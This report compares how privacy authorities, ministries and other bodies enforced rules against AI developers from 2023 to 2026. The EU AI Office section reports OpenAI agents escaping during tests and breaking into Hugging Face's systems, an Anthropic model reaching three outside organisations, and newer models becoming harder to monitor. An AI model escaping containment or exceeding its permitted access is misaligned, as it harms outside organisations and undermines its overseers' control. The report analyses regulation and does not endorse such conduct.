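| Brazil | July 2024 | Ordered Meta to stop training AI on users' posts | Lifted after 59 days, with conditions | Privacy, children |
| Ireland | August 2024 | Took X to court over the training of its chatbot, Grok | X agreed to stop using some European posts | Privacy |
| Italy | December 2024 | Fined OpenAI €15 million | A court annulled the fine in 2026 | Privacy, children |
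| Italy | January 2025 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop using Italians' data | App unavailable in Italian app stores | Privacy |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Advised DeepSeek to suspend its app | No new downloads for 72 days | Privacy |
| Italy | April 2025 | Fined Luka, developer of the companion chatbot Replika | €5 million | Privacy, children |
| **Ministries and similar departments** | | | | |
| South Korea's science ministry | Since January 2026 | No penalties | Fines on hold until at least January 2027 | AI safety, labelling |
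| US Commerce Department | June 2026 | Required a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models | Fable 5 offline worldwide for about two and a half weeks | National security |
| EU AI Office | August and October 2026 | Demanded information from developers | No fine or order yet | AI safety, copyright |
| **Bodies under party or presidential control** | | | | |
| China's internet regulator | Since August 2023 | Vets AI services before launch and removes unlawful ones | Thousands of products removed | Mainly control of content |
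| US Federal Trade Commission | October 2026 | Demanded documents and testimony | Investigation continuing | Consumer protection |

### Privacy authorities acted first

Italy's data-protection authority was the first Western regulator to take a major AI chatbot offline. On 30 March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, ten days after a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, added an age check and a form for objecting to training, and restored the service on 28 April.

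The fine that followed achieved less than the order, which had changed the product within a month. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company called nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. A ranking of regulators by fines would have left out the order and credited Italy with the annulled €15 million.

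Independence doesn't explain why Italy acted. About thirty European authorities had the same law and similar protection from ministers, but only Italy's blocked ChatGPT. Several others opened inquiries, and the authorities together set up a task force. Italy could legally issue its order because OpenAI had no European headquarters until February 2024, which meant no other country's authority was in charge of the case. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had no European base either. Italy's authority blocked it within days of asking how it used personal data, after the company replied that EU law did not apply to it.

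Brazil and Ireland responded differently to the same plan by Meta to train AI on users' public posts. The Irish authority asked Meta to wait in June 2024, and Meta paused its plan in Europe without a formal order. Meta went ahead in May 2025 after making changes. Brazil's authority, by then autonomous from the presidency, ordered Meta to suspend the plan on 2 July 2024 and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. It lifted the order on 30 August, once Meta had promised to inform users, make it easier to object and leave out children's data. The Irish request delayed Meta's training for much longer than the Brazilian order did, although Brazil's action looks tougher in the table.

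South Korea's case against DeepSeek was also informal at first. The privacy commission recommended a suspension, and DeepSeek stopped new downloads on 15 February 2025. The commission then found that the company had sent users' data abroad without consent, including what they typed into the chatbot, and told it to correct this. Downloads resumed on 28 April, and the commission did not fine DeepSeek. It treated DeepSeek far more mildly than it later treated Coupang, probably because DeepSeek's app was new and the company cooperated, whereas Coupang had leaked millions of customers' data.

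A fine also matters less if the authority cannot collect it. Dutch, French, Greek and Italian authorities have fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI more than €90 million in total. Clearview has no European base, and there is no sign that it has paid.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office belongs to DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital department, which also manages EU funding for AI research, computing centres and companies' use of AI. The Office is not a separate legal body, and its head is a Commission official without a protected term. Only the Commission can impose a fine. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is responsible for both promoting European AI and enforcing the AI Act.

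The Office itself also combines promotion and enforcement. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Its lead scientific adviser's brief covers innovation and adoption as well as testing models, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. If Carrigan is right that the trouble comes from helping and restraining the same companies, the risk is greatest with European developers such as France's Mistral, which EU programmes are meant to strengthen, because the department has less reason to favour OpenAI and Anthropic.

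Until its powers took effect in August 2026, the EU AI Office depended on companies' goodwill. That spring, Anthropic declined a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesman responded that the Office would make sure it got access, if needed, once it had its powers. Anthropic later offered the cybersecurity agency access before August, and the approaching deadline may have influenced that offer.

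Since 2 August the Office has had three main powers over general-purpose models, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out in order of severity:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself. The developer may have to provide access to the source code.
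3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent, Alphabet, the maximum would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can also accept a developer's promises, make them binding and close the matter, which could produce real changes that would not appear in statistics on fines.

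The Office sent its first formal demands on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, describes its earlier approach as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the demands covered protecting models from theft, giving outside evaluators access and monitoring models in use. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some leading developers got no safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. That may be sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether these companies have satisfied the Office or just have good relations with it.

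A second set of demands followed two incidents in the summer. During tests, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. On 11 September its spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) gives the full remarks. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

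The AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting. The office asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

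Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. It must first solve a legal problem, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. The Commission could argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but a court might disagree. If the Commission drops the cases for this reason, that will be weak evidence of whether its department was too friendly to industry.

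Four months is too short to judge the AI Office, but the social media record of its parent department, DG CONNECT, suggests what to expect. The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. DG CONNECT opened proceedings against X that December, and the Commission fined X €120 million two years later. A department that promotes the digital economy was therefore willing to fine a large American company, even after President Trump had threatened tariffs over EU digital rules. At the same pace, the first AI Act fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028.

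The Office will need more people to go much further than asking questions. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that it have at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act also gave it the job of supervising AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and systems built into very large platforms.

### National enforcement and a delayed law

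National authorities have less enforcement on record. They are responsible for most other AI systems, and several of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025, but no national fine under the Act seems to be public. Poland's commission has received complaints and announced its first inspection targets. Uuk reports that governments compared their experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices at an EU meeting on 18 November. Some of this work may be enforcement that has not yet led to a published decision.

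Much of the law that national authorities were supposed to enforce does not apply yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. An official version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, published with the Commission's *Article 91*, includes the amendments. One of the affected duties, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, now starts on 2 December 2027.

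The Commission presented the delay as part of a package to simplify rules and make European companies more competitive. Technical standards were also late, which was a fair reason for delay because companies can't easily follow standards that don't exist. But the Commission, which proposed the delay, also enforces the Act. As with Britain's shelved plan for compulsory testing, a government's wish to promote AI affected which rules could be enforced. An independent national regulator could not have prevented this, because it would have had to enforce the same amended law.

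### South Korea: a ministry with a very small fine

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has had legal power over AI companies since 22 January 2026, when the AI Basic Act took effect. The Act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must assess and reduce risks, and large foreign companies need a representative in Korea.

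A company can be fined up to 30 million won for failing to inform users, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying a ministry order. A developer that neglects its safety duties therefore risks a fine only if it also disobeys an order to correct the problem. Coupang's privacy fine was more than 20,000 times that maximum.

During the grace period for fines, the ministry also plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. It has issued no fines because it promised this grace period before it had any cases. The promise is better evidence than the lack of fines of how a ministry that promotes AI approaches enforcement, but new laws often start with a grace period. Several of Europe's independent privacy authorities were also lenient at first when the GDPR was new.

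### China: approval before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China has intervened against more AI products than any other body in the table. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if they offer the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. This is officially a filing, but it works much like a licence because the company has to wait for the regulator to accept it. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

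A technical standard from February 2024 requires the companies to prove that they have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with political content, followed by discrimination, commercial violations, breaches of individual rights and unreliable answers. Under the standard, developers should also watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but there is no pass mark for those dangers.

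The regulator also acts after launch. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, including apps that faked people's faces or voices. Local offices have ordered small companies to stop offering access to ChatGPT without a filing. The regulator has handled far more cases than any Western authority, but most involved minor products. Its main task is controlling speech, which gives it a strong reason to act that is unrelated to AI safety.

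Even this regulator softened its rules after publishing a strict draft on its own in April 2023. Seven bodies, including the ministries for science and industry, issued the final version in July. It exempted research and internal use, and required companies to take steps to improve the accuracy of training data rather than guarantee it. China's weak economy and its competition with the United States may have led to the same changes without the ministries. But the episode suggests that a ministry can soften AI rules by helping to write them, even if it doesn't host the regulator.

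### The Commerce Department stops two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, in a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). No privacy authority had previously made a company withdraw its most advanced models worldwide.

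Two weeks later, a second letter allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted all the controls (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

This order is a clear counterexample to the claim that a department that promotes industry will never act against a large domestic company. It reached hundreds of millions of users and hurt one of the country's leading AI developers while it was competing with foreign rivals. The head of the department issued the order, so it was not the work of a safety unit that the department had failed to control.

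The order is much weaker evidence that such a department would enforce well. Anthropic had not broken any published rule. The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that could help attackers find flaws in software. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow trick, which revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that the US government and the British institute had both helped test the safeguards before the launch. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government has not published evidence that the company was wrong.

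Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department's testing centre had done the evaluation and acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter. Export licences normally involve the State, Defense and Energy departments, so issuing the order by letter removed a check on the commerce secretary.

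The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and that three of the department's published opinions implied that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the Trump administration had itself dropped the Biden-era rule that would have put the most advanced models on the export-control list.

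Nobody outside the government knows the motive. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter, and Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government's poor relationship with Anthropic makes it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to hurt a company it disliked. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a security risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its models. A tally of government action against AI companies could include that label, although Anthropic was labelled a risk after asking for more restrictions on AI.

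The export-control bureau's other work also seems to reflect political priorities. As of July 2026, it had added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures reported by S&P Global. The gap began around the time of a trade truce with China. If the truce explains the gap, trade interests held back the bureau's routine enforcement in the same months that it took its most dramatic action.

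The order did influence other companies. On 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The government's framework for testing new models is officially voluntary, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, says it is so in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the framework was still secret in October, so even the range of models it covered was unclear. One order can thus have more effect than many fines, but companies cannot plan around secret requirements.

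### The Federal Trade Commission and its lost protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the demands to growing public concern about advanced models. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

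The FTC has in practice lost most of its protection from presidential control. By law it is an independent commission whose members serve seven-year terms, and the president may remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners without such a reason, and that September the Supreme Court let one of the dismissals take effect while it considered the case. A February 2025 executive order also requires independent agencies to follow the president's interpretation of the law and to send major rules to the White House for review.

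The US Federal Trade Commission's record on AI has changed with the government. It opened an investigation into OpenAI under Biden in July 2023. In 2024 it accused Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, of helping people produce fake reviews, and imposed an order on the company. It cancelled that order in December 2025, citing Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for a review of past FTC cases that might burden innovation. Ten months later it demanded documents from two of the country's largest AI developers.

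One would expect roughly this instability from a regulator close to the president, though the summer's incidents would have put pressure on any consumer agency. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order first, and can fine the company only if it breaks that order. The documents the FTC collects may matter more than any penalty, particularly if they show that a company's safety claims were false.

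### Other explanations for the pattern

Independent privacy authorities account for nine of the fourteen rows in the table, and they acted years before any Western ministry. The age of their law explains this lead at least as well as their independence does. The GDPR had applied for almost five years when Italy blocked ChatGPT, whereas South Korea's ministry gained its powers in January 2026 and the AI Office in August 2026. After enforcing the GDPR for as long as the AI Office has enforced the AI Act, the Italian authority had hardly fined anyone.

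Differences in regulators' legal powers explain many of the differences in how severely they acted. South Korea's ministry could not impose a fine large enough to hurt a company. Italy could stop ChatGPT quickly because the GDPR allows emergency orders, and the Commerce Department could act within hours because it claimed a power that required no hearing or published finding. The AI Office has to build a case that will survive in court. A careful regulator will therefore look slower than an arbitrary one, and a comparison based only on severity would wrongly favor the arbitrary one.

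Complaints seem to matter less. The Italian, Brazilian and Korean authorities could all act on their own initiative, and the cases against ChatGPT and DeepSeek followed press reports and public alarm more than complaints. The AI Office's second set of demands and the FTC investigation also came after widely reported incidents. A regulator that has not acted may be lenient, or it may have had no comparable reason to act.

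Most of the actions outside China and the United States also targeted foreign companies. Italy acted against American and Chinese developers, Brazil against Meta, and the EU's incident inquiry concerns two American companies. Scatter Lab is the only domestic developer that a privacy authority in the table punished. These countries have few large AI companies of their own, so this isn't necessarily favouritism, but acting against a foreign company doesn't show whether a regulator can resist its own industry. The Commerce Department did resist its own industry when it issued its order, but for reasons that may not apply to a company on better terms with the president.

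The table provides much less evidence about AI safety than its length suggests, because the actions had different purposes. The privacy cases were about consent, children and leaked data, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control. Among the Western actions, only the Commerce Department's order and some of the AI Office's questions mainly concerned such dangers, and both bodies belong to departments that promote industry. Privacy authorities had no mandate to deal with these dangers, so their inaction on them is not evidence of leniency.

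The AI Office could soon provide better evidence, because it applies one law to American, Chinese and European developers. If it investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over their incidents, observers can check whether it makes the same demands of Mistral after a comparable failure. It has not yet named the companies that received its first demands, and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether it was one of them.
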